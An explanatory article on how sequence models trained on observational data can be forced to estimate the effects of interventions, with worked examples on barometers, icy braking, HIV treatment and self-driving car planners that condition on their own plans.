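# Interventions in sequence models learned from observational data

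## What is the difference between seeing and doing in a sequence model?

A sequence model assigns a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, given the items before it. In language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, the items are fragments of words. In other sequence models, they may be a weather station's daily readings, a patient's treatments and test results, or the movements of cars at a junction. Engineers fit the model to a large collection of past sequences by adjusting its internal numbers to make those sequences as probable as possible. They can then use the model to continue sequences that are not in the collection.

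Many of the questions people ask a sequence model concern actions, such as what the car behind will do if this one changes lanes, or how a patient will fare on a higher dose. A user can write the action into the sequence and let the model predict the rest, but the model learned from records of what tended to follow the action when people took it for their own reasons. The user usually wants to know what would follow if someone took the action regardless of those reasons. Writers on causation call the first seeing and the second doing, and the two can differ greatly.

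### Next steps and rollouts

A joint distribution gives a probability to every complete sequence. The chain rule of probability turns it into a product of next-step predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". A model that supplies every factor on the right also supplies the joint distribution on the left. When the items are in the order they happened, the product is a time-ordered factorisation, in which each variable depends only on earlier ones.

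To generate a sequence, a computer works through the factors from left to right. It draws a value for x₁, puts that value into the second factor to draw x₂, and continues to the end. Each run is called a rollout, and the share of storms or collisions in ten thousand rollouts estimates their probability under the model. In a forced rollout, the user fixes some of the variables instead of letting the computer draw them. The computer skips the factors for those variables and puts the fixed values into every later factor, as it would with drawn values.

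That procedure is the same wherever the training sequences came from, but their origin matters a great deal for questions about actions. Most are observational data, records of what happened when nobody set the actions for the sake of the study. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of a statistics primer, contrast such records with the randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so nothing else about the subjects can explain why some got it and others did not. A log of ordinary driving lacks this protection because the drivers braked in response to something they saw.

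### The barometer and the storm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a version of the standard example, in which atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's reading and whether a storm occurs, but the barometer does not affect the weather. A low reading is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger gives no additional reason to expect one.

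Suppose, for illustration, that the pressure is low on 30% of days. On those days, the needle reads low 95% of the time and a storm follows 60% of the time. On the other days, the needle reads low 5% of the time because of instrument faults, and a storm follows 10% of the time. Given the pressure, the needle reading and the storm are independent.

Over a thousand days, pressure is low on 300. The needle reads low on 285 of those days and falsely reads low on 35 of the other 700, for a total of 320 low readings. Pressure is low for 89% of these readings. Storms follow about 174 of the 320, so the chance of a storm given a low reading is roughly 55%, compared with 25% over all days.

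If someone holds the barometer needle down on all thousand days, low pressure still occurs on 300 of them and storms still follow on 250. The chance of a storm is therefore 25%.

Conditioning is the operation behind the 55%: updating beliefs about everything else after observing that a variable took a value. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe it as narrowing attention to the cases in which the variable has that value, which changes nothing in the world. The 25% comes from an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts its dependence on its usual causes. Written as sums over the two states of the pressure, the calculations differ in a single term:

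Seeing: P(storm | needle low) = Σ P(storm | pressure) · P(pressure | needle low)

Doing: P(storm | do(needle low)) = Σ P(storm | pressure) · P(pressure)

The link from pressure to storm is the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. The observer's weights are 89 to 11 because the needle tells them something about the pressure. Someone who sets the needle by hand learns nothing about the pressure from it, so their weights are 30 to 70. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) likewise explains that conditioning reweights the common cause and intervention does not. In its limiting case, two variables each copy their common cause exactly, so observing one makes the other certain, while forcing one leaves the other at its ordinary frequency.

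### Cutting an arrow

A causal graph has a point for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the barometer's graph, one arrow runs from the pressure to the needle and another from the pressure to the storm. No arrow joins the needle and the storm. Pushing the needle down with a finger deletes the arrow from pressure to needle, because the finger now sets the needle's position regardless of the pressure. The arrow from pressure to storm remains, but no path connects the needle and the storm any longer.

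The symbol *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* (2009) is an influential treatment of the subject. For Pearl, each arrow belongs to a mechanism, a rule by which a variable gets its value from its causes. do(X = x) means that an outside process replaces the rule for X with the fixed value x and leaves all the other rules alone. P(Y | do(X = x)) is then the distribution of Y in the altered system. Under this definition, seeing and doing sometimes give the same probability. In the barometer's graph, no arrow enters the pressure, so there is none to cut, and a person who could lower the pressure would face the same 60% chance of a storm as a person who only measured it low.

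Setting a variable "from outside" requires more than human control over it. The Encyclopedia entry describes an experimenter who looks up the atmospheric pressure and then freely chooses to set the dial to match. The dial's readings still correlate with storms, because the experimenter has restored the arrow from pressure to dial that the intervention was supposed to delete. A proper intervention must therefore have no common cause with the outcome. It must also affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. Giving a patient a pill fails this second condition if the act of giving it cheers the patient into recovery and the drug does nothing. Randomising the action solves the first problem but not, by itself, the second.

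Who set the barometer also affects what we can infer from its reading afterwards. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the example over time and adds a dog that can press the barometer. A press makes the barometer read high in the next period regardless of the pressure, so that reading is not evidence about the pressure.

### Confounders and spurious correlations

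The pressure in this example is a confounder, a common cause of an action (here, what happens to the needle) and a later outcome (the storm). A confounder is hidden if the data do not record it. The pressure creates a spurious correlation between the needle and the storm, meaning a dependence that does not come from the first variable affecting the second. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the textbook case of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both are more common in hot weather. Closing the ice cream shops would not change the crime rate.

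Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains that a confounder cannot be defined as any variable that correlates with both the action and the outcome, because a variable on the path from cause to effect also fits that description. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure correlates with taking the drug and with recovering, but it is not a confounder. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what responds to what. Pearl's general point is that a joint distribution does not contain that knowledge, so it determines correlations and conditional probabilities but not confounding, spurious correlation or effects.

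For sequence models this is awkward, since a joint distribution is precisely what they learn.

### Any order will do

The product of next-step factors does not contain the missing causal knowledge, even though each item depends on the ones before it, because the chain rule works in every order. *Causality*, a section of the textbook of the same name (Pearl, 2019), illustrates this with fire and smoke. Their joint distribution is the probability of fire times the probability of smoke given fire, but it is also the probability of smoke times the probability of fire given smoke. Both products give the same number for every combination, so neither can show that putting out the fire stops the smoke but clearing the smoke does not stop the fire.

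To apply this to forced rollouts, suppose the barometer records hold two entries per day, the needle reading in the morning and whether there was a storm in the evening, but not the pressure. One engineer fits a model that draws the needle first and then the storm, and another fits a model that draws the storm first and then the needle. Both models reproduce the records perfectly, and both assign a probability of about 17% to a low needle followed by a storm. More records of the same kind could not distinguish the two models.

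We can now force a variable in each case. Besides forcing the needle low, we can imagine a machine that summons a storm in the evening and ask how often the needle was low that morning. The true answer is the ordinary 32%, because nothing done in the evening can change the morning.

| How the rollout proceeds | Chance of a storm after forcing the needle low | Chance of a low morning needle when someone forces an evening storm |
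|---|---|---|
| Needle, then storm | 55% | 32% |
| Storm, then needle | 25% | 70% |
| Pressure, then needle, then storm | 25% | 32% |
| True effect of the intervention | 25% | 32% |

The two models that omit the pressure give the same probabilities for everything in the records but different predictions for both interventions. The model that runs in time order correctly predicts the effect of the storm machine because it draws the morning's needle before the storm. It wrongly predicts the effect of forcing the needle because its second factor is the observer's 55%, which includes the influence of the unrecorded pressure. The model that runs backwards is right about forcing the needle only by luck. It draws the storm first, so forcing the needle could never change the storm in that model, even in a world where the needle triggered storms.

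Adding the pressure to the records, in its correct place in the time order, corrects both answers. The rollout samples low pressure 30% of the time, its natural frequency, then forces the needle, and then samples the storm from a conditional distribution that takes the pressure into account. Forcing the needle therefore no longer adds information about the air pressure.

Time order therefore helps to identify causes, but it is an assumption about the world that someone adds to the distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a theorem of Pearl's that the distribution determines the whole causal graph if causes always come before their effects, every combination of values has some chance of occurring, the distribution fits the graph in two technical senses, and no variable is missing. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues,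 2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, gives the general reason for needing such conditions: different processes can produce the same probability distribution, so statistics alone do not reveal how a system would behave under intervention.

### The claim in two parts

A user can force a sequence model, fitted to observational data in time order, to follow a chosen action. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) does this for driving, forcing one road user's movements and rolling out everyone else's. The paper claims that the forced rollout approximates the intervention if there are no confounders. If there are confounders, it claims that the rollout may be wrong, but that working in time order still removes some of the spurious correlations that plain conditioning would let in.

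The table shows both parts, at least for the weather. When the pressure is recorded, no hidden common cause remains, and the forced rollout gives the true effect in both columns. When the pressure is missing, forcing an evening storm in a time-ordered rollout leaves the chance of a low needle that morning at 32%, whereas conditioning on the storm would raise it to 70%. But the needle still appears to affect the storm, whose estimated chance is 55% instead of the correct 25%. A million more days of the same records would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

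## When does forcing an action in the model give its true effect?

Pushing a barometer's needle does not affect the weather, so the right answer in that example was the ordinary frequency of storms. Most actions people ask about do have effects, and records of those actions mix the effect with spurious correlation. A forced rollout can still separate the two exactly if the records contain every common cause of the action and the outcome.

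### Deleting a factor

Write h for the recorded history before an action, x for the action and y for the outcome. In time order, their joint distribution is

P(h, x, y) = P(h) · P(x | h) · P(y | h, x)

The middle factor describes how people chose the action in light of the history. An intervention sets x regardless of the history, so this factor no longer applies. The other two still do. The history came before the action, so forcing the action cannot change P(h). And if h contains every common cause, the outcome responds to the action in the same way whoever chose it, so P(y | h, x) also stands. Deleting the middle factor leaves P(h) · P(y | h, x), and adding up over all possible histories gives

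P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(h) · P(y | h, x)

Pearl calls the general version the truncated factorisation. It starts from the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. An intervention removes the factors for the forced variables and sets those variables to their forced values in the remaining factors.

A sequence model predicts each item from all the earlier ones, not only from its direct causes. When no common cause is missing, this gives the same prediction as using the direct causes alone. The reason is that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything else it does not affect (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). An item cannot affect earlier ones, so once its direct causes are known, the other earlier items add nothing to the prediction. An engineer with complete records in time order therefore does not need to know which arrows the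 causal graph contains.

As in the barometer example, conditioning differs only in the weights: it uses P(h | x) in place of P(h).

### Braking on ice

Suppose the road is icy on 20% of journeys, and drivers brake early on 90% of the icy journeys and 10% of the others. Early braking lowers the risk of a skid from 50% to 30% on icy roads and from 5% to 2% on other roads.

| Out of 10,000 journeys | Journeys | Skids |
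|---|---|---|
| Ice, early braking | 1,800 | 540 |
| Ice, no early braking | 200 | 100 |
| No ice, early braking | 800 | 16 |
| No ice, no early braking | 7,200 | 360 |

In these records, 556 of the 2,600 journeys with early braking (21.4%) end in a skid, as do 460 of the 7,400 without it (6.2%). Early braking appears to more than triple the risk, because 69% of the journeys with early braking were on ice, compared with under 3% of the rest.

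Now make every driver brake early. Ice still covers 2,000 journeys, of which 600 end in a skid, and the other 8,000 journeys add 160 skids. The rate is 7.6%. If nobody brakes early, there are 1,000 skids on ice and 400 elsewhere, and the rate is 14%. Early braking nearly halves the risk:

P(skid | do(brake)) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076

P(skid | do(no brake)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

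A model that learned the sequence ice, braking, skid can produce either pair of numbers, depending on how someone uses it. In a forced rollout, the computer draws the road surface at its natural frequency, fixes the braking, and then draws the skid, which gives a 7.6% chance of skidding. Conditioning means letting the model run freely and keeping only the rollouts in which the driver happened to brake early, which gives 21.4%. A forced rollout also gives the wrong answer of 21.4% if the records list the braking before the road surface, because the model then draws ice 69% of the time after a forced brake.

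The gap disappears once the prefix, the part of the sequence the user supplies, already says that the road is icy. There is then only one history and nothing to average over. In symbols, dividing P(h) · P(y | h, x) by P(h) gives

P(y | do(x), h) = P(y | h, x)

On a road known to be icy, the risk of skidding with early braking is 30% whether someone forced the braking or observed it. A driver who asks what will happen if they brake here can therefore rely on ordinary next-step prediction, as long as the prefix contains the relevant past. The forced and observed risks differ for a road authority that wants to know whether requiring early braking would reduce skids over a whole winter, because the authority has to average over roads it has not seen.

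### Several actions in a row

In 1986 James Robins, who trained as a physician, worked out the mathematics for actions repeated over time, such as a patient taking a drug for years or a driver making many decisions in a minute. His result is called the g-formula. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace his interest partly to his own attempts to adjust patients' treatment as their test results changed. According to Wang and colleagues, other researchers later rediscovered the formula independently as the truncated factorisation.

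Repeated actions are hard to analyze because a single variable can be both an effect of earlier actions and a confounder for later ones. Smoking causes emphysema, for example, and emphysema predicts both later smoking and death. If an analyst compares only people with the same emphysema status, the comparison leaves out the harm that earlier smoking does through emphysema. If the analyst ignores emphysema, it confounds the effect of later smoking.

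Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate the solution with HIV treatment at two times, a₁ and a₂. Between them, doctors measure l, the patient's count of a type of immune cell, and use it in deciding on the second treatment. The outcome y is survival. The g-formula deletes the factors for both treatments and keeps the other two:

P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(l | a₁) · P(y | a₁, l, a₂)

This is a forced rollout written as a sum. The computer fixes the first treatment, draws a cell count given that treatment, then fixes the second treatment and draws the outcome.

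The cell count has to come from its distribution after the forced first treatment. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* has a made-up cohort of 15,000 people that illustrates this. Among those without the first exposure, 60% have a risk marker at the second step. If they also go without the second exposure, their risk of the outcome is 90% with the marker and 30% without it. The true risk with neither exposure is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. Using the marker's frequency in the whole cohort, 48%, instead gives 59%. Counting outcomes among the 3,990 people who had neither exposure gives 39%.

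The forced action can also follow a rule, such as braking whenever the car ahead is closer than 30 metres. The user then replaces the deleted factor with the rule. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* covers such rules, including those that draw the treatment at random from a distribution that depends on the patient's past.

A sequence model learns all the factors of the joint distribution at once, but before large neural networks, statisticians fitted each one separately. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* says that three successive treatments require a model for each batch of measurements given everything earlier, plus one for the outcome. The paper notes that when a batch contains several measurements, it is often unclear which should come first. Any order is causally valid, because no action falls between the measurements and the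 chain rule holds in any order.

### The conditions

The central requirement is that, given the recorded past, no hidden common cause links a forced action to a later outcome. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that if doctors choose treatments using unrecorded signs that also predict survival, the patients who received a treatment do not represent the whole population, and the records do not determine its effect. The truncated factorisation still holds in such a case, but *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) points out that it then also includes the hidden variables, so it may be impossible to calculate the result from the recorded ones.

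This condition is less demanding than recording everything. In the HIV example, a patient's underlying immune function can affect both the cell count and survival without being recorded. The formula still works because the doctors choose the second treatment using only the first treatment and the count. Pearl shows that it is enough to record the direct causes of the action. A driving log therefore has to contain whatever the driver reacted to, but it can leave out worn tyres the driver did not know about.

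The data also need action support, meaning that they contain each action of interest in each situation of interest. Deleting the factor P(x | h) amounts to dividing by it. In the ice example, only one driver in ten brakes early on a dry road, so each of those drivers gets a weight of ten. If no driver did, the division would be by zero and the records would hold no information about early braking on dry roads, though a neural network would still produce a probability. Support is harder to get for long sequences of actions, since ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 combinations. The requirement applies only to histories that can arise under the forced actions, so a rule that never calls for braking on dry roads needs no examples of it.

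Finally, the formula uses the true conditional probabilities, but a model only approximates them. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a failure they call the null paradox, in which a fitted g-formula can yield a treatment effect where none exists. This was one reason Robins later developed other methods.

Medical researchers usually add two more assumptions. *PROTECT-Preterm*, a protocol for studying probiotics in very premature infants, requires that each treatment strategy be well defined and that one infant's treatment not affect another's outcome. The first assumption also matters for driving, where a log may use "brake" for both a light touch and an emergency stop. Forcing that label then gives the effect of whatever mixture of the two the log contains. The second is easier to satisfy, because a model of a junction includes the other road users in the same sequence and can represent their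 reactions.

### Interventions on the model's own sampling

There is one system for which a forced rollout is always an exact intervention: the model's own sampling process. Each token (a word or fragment of a word) depends only on the earlier tokens and a fresh random number:

tokenₜ = f(earlier tokens, random numberₜ)

Forcing a token replaces only the rule that generates that token with a constant, so it fits Pearl's definition of an intervention. Only the tokens pass from one step to the next, and the random numbers used to sample them are independent, so there can be no hidden common cause. Pearl shows that in any such system, the ordinary joint distribution determines every causal effect. This holds even for a badly trained model, because the claim is only about how the model generates text.

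The claim does not carry over to the world that produced the text. Suppose an engineer trains a model on the 10,000 journeys but leaves out the road surface. Within the model, forcing early braking raises the frequency of skids from 6.2% to 21.4%, which anyone can confirm by running the rollouts. On the road, however, early braking lowers the frequency from 14% to 7.6%. The same can happen with any text whose writer acted on something the text does not mention.

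### Mazes, chess endgames and paper acceptance

Im, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines*, tested forced rollouts on problems with known causal graphs. They turned each variable into a string of tokens and joined the strings so that causes came before effects. Where the graph allowed several orders, they chose one at random for each example so the model wouldn't rely on one. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token. To estimate an effect, they sampled the confounder from the model, forced the action and averaged the outcomes.

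The maze was a four-by-four grid with the exit in the bottom right corner. Each walk began on a random open square and had six moves. The starting square was a confounder because it influenced both the choice of moves and the final distance from the exit. After training on 10,000 walks, the sequence model estimated the average remaining distance for all 4,096 possible six-move paths, and its estimates closely matched the true values. It was given only the starting square, yet its average error was slightly lower than that of a standard reinforcement-learning method that was given the position after every move. However, the sequence model made more large errors.

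In another test, the researchers forced only the first four moves. The sequence model drew the other two from how past walks had continued, and it stayed accurate. The reinforcement-learning method was wrong for nearly every path because it had learned the best next moves rather than the usual ones.

In the chess experiment, White had only a king, and Black had a king and a rook. The researchers wanted to know which piece Black should move on each of its first two turns to reach checkmate soonest, on average, across all 223,660 legal starting positions. They built three training sets of 500,000 games. In one set, the choice between king and rook was random. In the other two, it depended on the position of the kings, which made the position a confounder. When the model used every starting position, its estimates came within about 4% of the true values for all three sets. It correctly ranked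 moving the rook twice as best, with an average of 17.3 further moves to checkmate, compared with 22.8 after moving the king twice. Im and colleagues attribute the remaining error to White playing poorly in the training games but optimally in the test. This changed how the number of moves to checkmate depended on Black's choices, a relationship that the truncated factorisation assumes stays the same.

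One experiment estimated how much the word "theorem" in a computer science paper's abstract raised the paper's chance of acceptance. The abstracts were real, but the acceptance decisions were generated by a formula so that the true effect was known. The confounder was whether the title contained fashionable words such as "deep" and "neural". The model read only the abstract, which is usually enough to tell whether the title contains such words.

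| Estimated effect of "theorem", in percentage points | Weak confounding | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 6.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Ignoring the confounder | 6.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Forced action, pre-trained GPT-2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Forced action, same network without pre-training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With strong confounding, the estimate that ignores the confounder is almost six times too large, while the one from GPT-2, an early language model, is only about 10% too low. With weak confounding, ignoring the confounder works better, since there is little bias to remove and GPT-2's own errors are larger. The last row shows the importance of a well-fitted model. With the same data and causal graph, a network that had not first learned English from other text gave an estimate near zero.

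The method requires the full causal graph, with every variable observed. It can force only the first actions in a sequence, because the model has to sample the rest afterwards.

### Building the causal structure in

Madapathi (2026) points out in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that a general-purpose network can learn the correct effects without any causal machinery when nothing is hidden and the data cover the relevant actions. Madapathi then tested whether causal structure helps when data are limited.

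The test systems were simulations with 10 or 20 variables. Each variable depended on noise and on the values of some of the others one step earlier. During training, each action set a randomly chosen variable to a random value, so no hidden cause could affect both the action and the outcome. A planner then received six possible actions, simulated each for three steps with a learned model, and rejected any that seemed likely to push a safety variable past its limit.

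Madapathi's structured model had a separate small network for each variable and learned which variables affect which. When an action set a variable, it overwrote that variable's value. The alternatives to this model were three general-purpose networks that took the action as one more input. Scores measure safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner that has the true equations and 1 matches a planner that assumes actions change nothing.

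| Test | Structured model | Best general-purpose network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, one forced | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, two forced at once | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, one forced | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, two forced at once | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The difference in the top row is within the noise, as the structured model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. With two forced variables, it was safer in at least 13 of 15. The training data never contained two forced variables at once. The structure made up for this missing action support by letting the model combine effects it had learned separately. The results for 20 variables come from only two simulated systems, and all the simulations followed the kind of equations the structured model assumes, which favours it.

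Much of the general-purpose networks' disadvantage came from treating the action as an ordinary input. Madapathi also ran them as forced rollouts, where the network predicted the next state without an action, the planner overwrote the forced variables, and the prediction continued from there. With 10 variables and one forced, this improved the transformer's score from 0.45 to 0.36 without retraining. Every score in the right-hand column comes from a network used this way. A version that put structure in the wrong place, on internal variables it learned itself, scored 0.68, worse than all the general-purpose networks, because setting an internal variable did not correspond to setting the observed one.

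In an earlier version of the paper, Madapathi claimed that the structured model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a transformer, but withdrew the claim after discovering that the structured model had learned a graph with no arrows. The test was also flawed because the dangerous action values lay outside the range in the training data. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

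## Why does conditioning on a planned future mislead about how others will react?

The planner of a self-driving car, the software that chooses its path, compares candidate plans for the next few seconds and needs to predict what other road users would do under each one. An easy way is to give the prediction model the whole plan and compute the others' movements given that plan. But the model learned from logs in which drivers were reacting to everyone else, so the path a driver took is evidence of what the others did. Conditioning on a candidate plan uses it as the same kind of evidence, although a path the planner has just invented provides none. As with early braking on icy roads, the error occurs even with complete records and a perfectly fitted model.

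### Two cars in a queue

Seff and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car stopped behind another car. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead car moves off with probability 0.5. The driver behind watches it and, a moment later, moves forward with probability 0.9 if the lead car has gone and 0.02 if it has not.

In 1,000 such stops, the lead car moves off 500 times, and the rear car follows in 450 of those. In the other 500, the rear driver moves by mistake 10 times and hits the lead car each time. So the rear car moves 460 times, and in 97.8% of those cases the lead car has already moved off. A planner that conditions on "the rear car moves" therefore computes a 2.2% risk of collision.

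Now the planner controls the rear car and moves it forward regardless of what happens ahead. The lead car's driver is not reacting to the car behind, so the lead car still moves off in only 500 of the 1,000 cases, and the risk of collision is 50%.

| Plan for the rear car | Chance the lead car moves, by conditioning | Chance the lead car moves, by forced rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 97.8% | 50% |
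| Stay put | 9.3% | 50% |

Judging by the conditional probabilities, the rear car can raise the lead car's chance of moving by almost 90 percentage points just by driving at it, when in fact it has no influence. A careful planner would wait until the lead car has moved. A forced rollout of that rule gives no collisions, so waiting is clearly better than moving regardless. Under conditioning, however, moving regardless already looks about 98% safe, so waiting seems to add little.

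### The weight on each future

Let xₜ be the planner's action at step t and yₜ the action of another agent, the field's word for any road user. "The past" means the scene and everything both of them did before step t. Suppose that neither can react to the other within a single step. Seff and colleagues make this assumption for steps of half a second, because an unimpaired driver generally needs at least that long to release the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes. The time-ordered factorisation is then

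p(x, y) = Π p(xₜ | past) · Π p(yₜ | past)

where Π means multiplying over all the steps. Forcing the plan deletes the planner's factors and leaves the other agent's:

p(y | do(x)) = Π p(yₜ | past)

Conditioning keeps both products and divides by p(x), the overall probability of the plan in the records:

p(y | x) = p(y | do(x)) · [ Π p(xₜ | past) / p(x) ]

The expression in square brackets is a weight on each possible future. Its numerator is the probability that a driver would have carried out the plan if the other agent had behaved as in y. Its denominator is the average of that probability over all forced rollouts. Conditioning therefore favours futures in which a driver would probably have carried out the plan. In the queue, the numerator is 0.9 if the lead car goes and 0.02 if it stays, and the average is 0.46. The weights are therefore 1.96 and 0.043, which turn the true 50–50 split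 into 97.8% and 2.2%.

Conditioning on a planned future usually makes the plan look too safe. People mostly pull out, merge or move off when it is safe, so the futures in which they did are mostly safe ones.

In a forced rollout, other agents cannot respond to steps the planner has not yet taken. The formula's factor for yₜ contains only the planner's actions before step t, and the factors for later steps add up to one when summed over everything the other agent might do later. Changing the end of the plan therefore has no effect on the prediction for the beginning. Under conditioning, the end of the plan does affect that prediction, because the weight contains the probability of the planner's later actions given yₜ. Seff and colleagues use the term "acausal conditioning" for predicting an early step with knowledge of another agent's later steps.

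If the plan has only one action, the weight is exactly one, because a driver chooses that action based on a past that is already fixed. The error begins with the second action, which a driver would have chosen after seeing how the other car behaved in the meantime. The error can then grow quickly, because the weight is a product with one factor per action. If each of ten later actions is half as likely when the other car keeps going as when it yields, conditioning divides the odds that the other car keeps going by 1,024.

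The weight also equals 1 whenever the planner's car would have done the same thing regardless of what the other agent did. For example, if the planner is in the lead car of the queue, conditioning correctly predicts a 90% chance that the car behind will follow.

Information theorists reached the same distinction in a different way. In *Directed Information*, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) call the other agent's product a causally conditioned distribution and split the joint distribution into two such products, one for each agent. In *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, Raginsky (2011) shows that this product matches Pearl's truncated factorisation. Tatikonda and Mitter had developed it separately while studying communication channels with feedback, where a sender chooses each signal after learning what the receiver got.

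### An aggressive merge

Driving a stationary car into the one in front is an obvious mistake that a planner's other safeguards would probably prevent. Merging is harder, because other drivers do react to a car that pushes in, and the planner has to judge how strongly. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, imagine a robot car that plans to enter a roundabout and force a human driver already on it to yield. In their illustration, a model that conditions on the plan gives a 100% chance that the human yields, but the true chance is 70%. The human has the right of way and sees the robot car's movements only as they happen, so in the other 30% of cases the human tries to pass first and the cars may collide.

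Tang and colleagues explain the error by saying that the conditional model describes a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance. This is useful for understanding the timing, but conditioning computes something slightly different. In the queue, the 97.8% comes from selecting the occasions on which the lead car had moved, without changing what anyone knew. Telling the lead driver that the car behind is about to move might not make that driver move at all.

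Real drivers act partly on what they expect others to do, and *Prediction by Anticipation* (2020) builds a prediction method on this idea. But a driver can only anticipate from what is already visible, such as a car edging forward or slowing near a gap. A forced rollout includes that kind of anticipation, since the visible signs are part of the past in p(yₜ | past). It leaves out only reactions to movements that there are no visible signs of yet.

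Tang and colleagues then tested the argument in a simulation of two cars approaching a point where their paths cross. Both cars follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that computes a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the distance to whatever is in front of it. The car that would reach the crossing sooner at its current speed has the right of way, and the other brakes as if the crossing were an obstacle. The simulation adds random noise to every acceleration and advances in ten steps of 0.2 seconds.

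Both cars start 15 metres from the crossing. The human car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human car has the right of way. The robot car plans to accelerate to 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, which is five times the highest acceleration the driver model produces without noise. It would reach the crossing after about 1.8 seconds, roughly a tenth of a second before the human car if the human car holds its speed.

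To find the effect of executing this plan, the researchers fixed the robot car's trajectory and simulated the human car's response. To find the conditional distribution, they used likelihood weighting, which also fixes the trajectory and simulates the response but then weights each run by the probability of the fixed trajectory in that run. Likelihood weighting therefore implements the formula derived above, which multiplies a forced rollout by the plan's likelihood.

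Over 10,000 trials, the conditional distribution implied that the human car always yields and the two cars never collide. When the robot car executed the plan, some human cars did not yield, and there were collisions. Even the human cars that yielded began braking much later than the conditional distribution implied. A human car that holds its speed keeps the right of way for most of the first second, so nothing in the driver model slows it down. In the runs where it keeps going, the driver model would have made the robot car brake hard. The robot car would have needed a long streak of extreme noise to keep accelerating, so conditioning on the plan gives those runs almost no weight.

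The noise can in principle produce any trajectory, so "never" here means too rarely to show up in the weighted trials. The simulation covers only one starting position and one plan, which Tang and colleagues chose because it was aggressive. It shows that the error can hide a serious danger, but provides little evidence of how often a planner would face such a danger.

Frequent replanning gives some protection, because a planner that recomputes its plan several times a second would detect that the human car had not slowed down. But by then the robot car is moving much faster and has less room to stop, and conditioning on the rest of the new plan reintroduces the same bias.

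### Conditional behaviour prediction

The practice that Tang and colleagues criticise got its name from *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021). The team, mostly from Waymo, wanted to improve on passive predictors, which forecast everyone's movements without accounting for the self-driving car's own plans. Such a forecast is the same whether or not the car's plan would make another driver brake. The team wanted to answer questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

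They considered rolling out all the agents step by step, which lets the user control some of them. But errors build up from step to step, the variety of the samples is hard to control, and modelling every agent jointly often takes too much computing. They also thought it risky for a safety-critical system to depend on random samples. Their model instead takes one vehicle's whole future trajectory, the query, and outputs a distribution over another vehicle's whole future in one pass.

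They trained it on 19 million driving scenarios. They chose a vehicle at random in each training example and supplied its actual future as the query in 95% of examples. In the other 5%, they supplied no query, so that the same network also learned to make passive predictions. Across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, supplying the query reduced the average error in the other vehicle's predicted position by 10%.

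That result concerns observation, where the query was what the vehicle actually did, and its driver had chosen it while watching the other vehicle. Any information the query carries about the other vehicle helps the prediction, whichever of the two was reacting. Acausal conditioning can therefore be more accurate on logged driving, as Tang and colleagues and Seff and colleagues both found when they tested trained models.

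Conditioning is the right calculation for questions about the logs themselves. If a sensor loses track of the lead car in the queue but records that the rear car moved, the best estimate of the probability that the lead car moved is 97.8%. Using the 50% figure for a forced move would ignore the evidence from the rear car.

Tolstaya and colleagues used conditioning in this way to measure how strongly two vehicles' futures are linked. They compared the prediction for vehicle B given a trajectory of vehicle A with the passive prediction for B, and averaged the difference over A's likely trajectories. The result, which they call the interactivity score, is the mutual information between the two futures, or how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

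Researchers can use the score to search large logs for interesting scenes, since most pairs of vehicles barely interact. The score can be computed without knowing what happened next, yet pairs with high scores tended to be those in which one vehicle's actual future greatly improved the prediction for the other. This pattern was weaker among the highest scores, where many vehicles were close together but almost stationary, which left little room for error in predicting their positions.

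Another use of the scores is deciding which vehicles to focus on. The team removed all but a few vehicles from each scene and predicted the self-driving car's path from those that remained. Keeping the highest-scoring vehicles worked better than keeping the nearest ones when they kept four or fewer, but worse when they kept more. In a variant, the low-scoring vehicles stayed in the scene as background, but the model no longer predicted their movements. This improved the predictions for the self-driving car, as long as the model still predicted the movements of the three highest-scoring vehicles.

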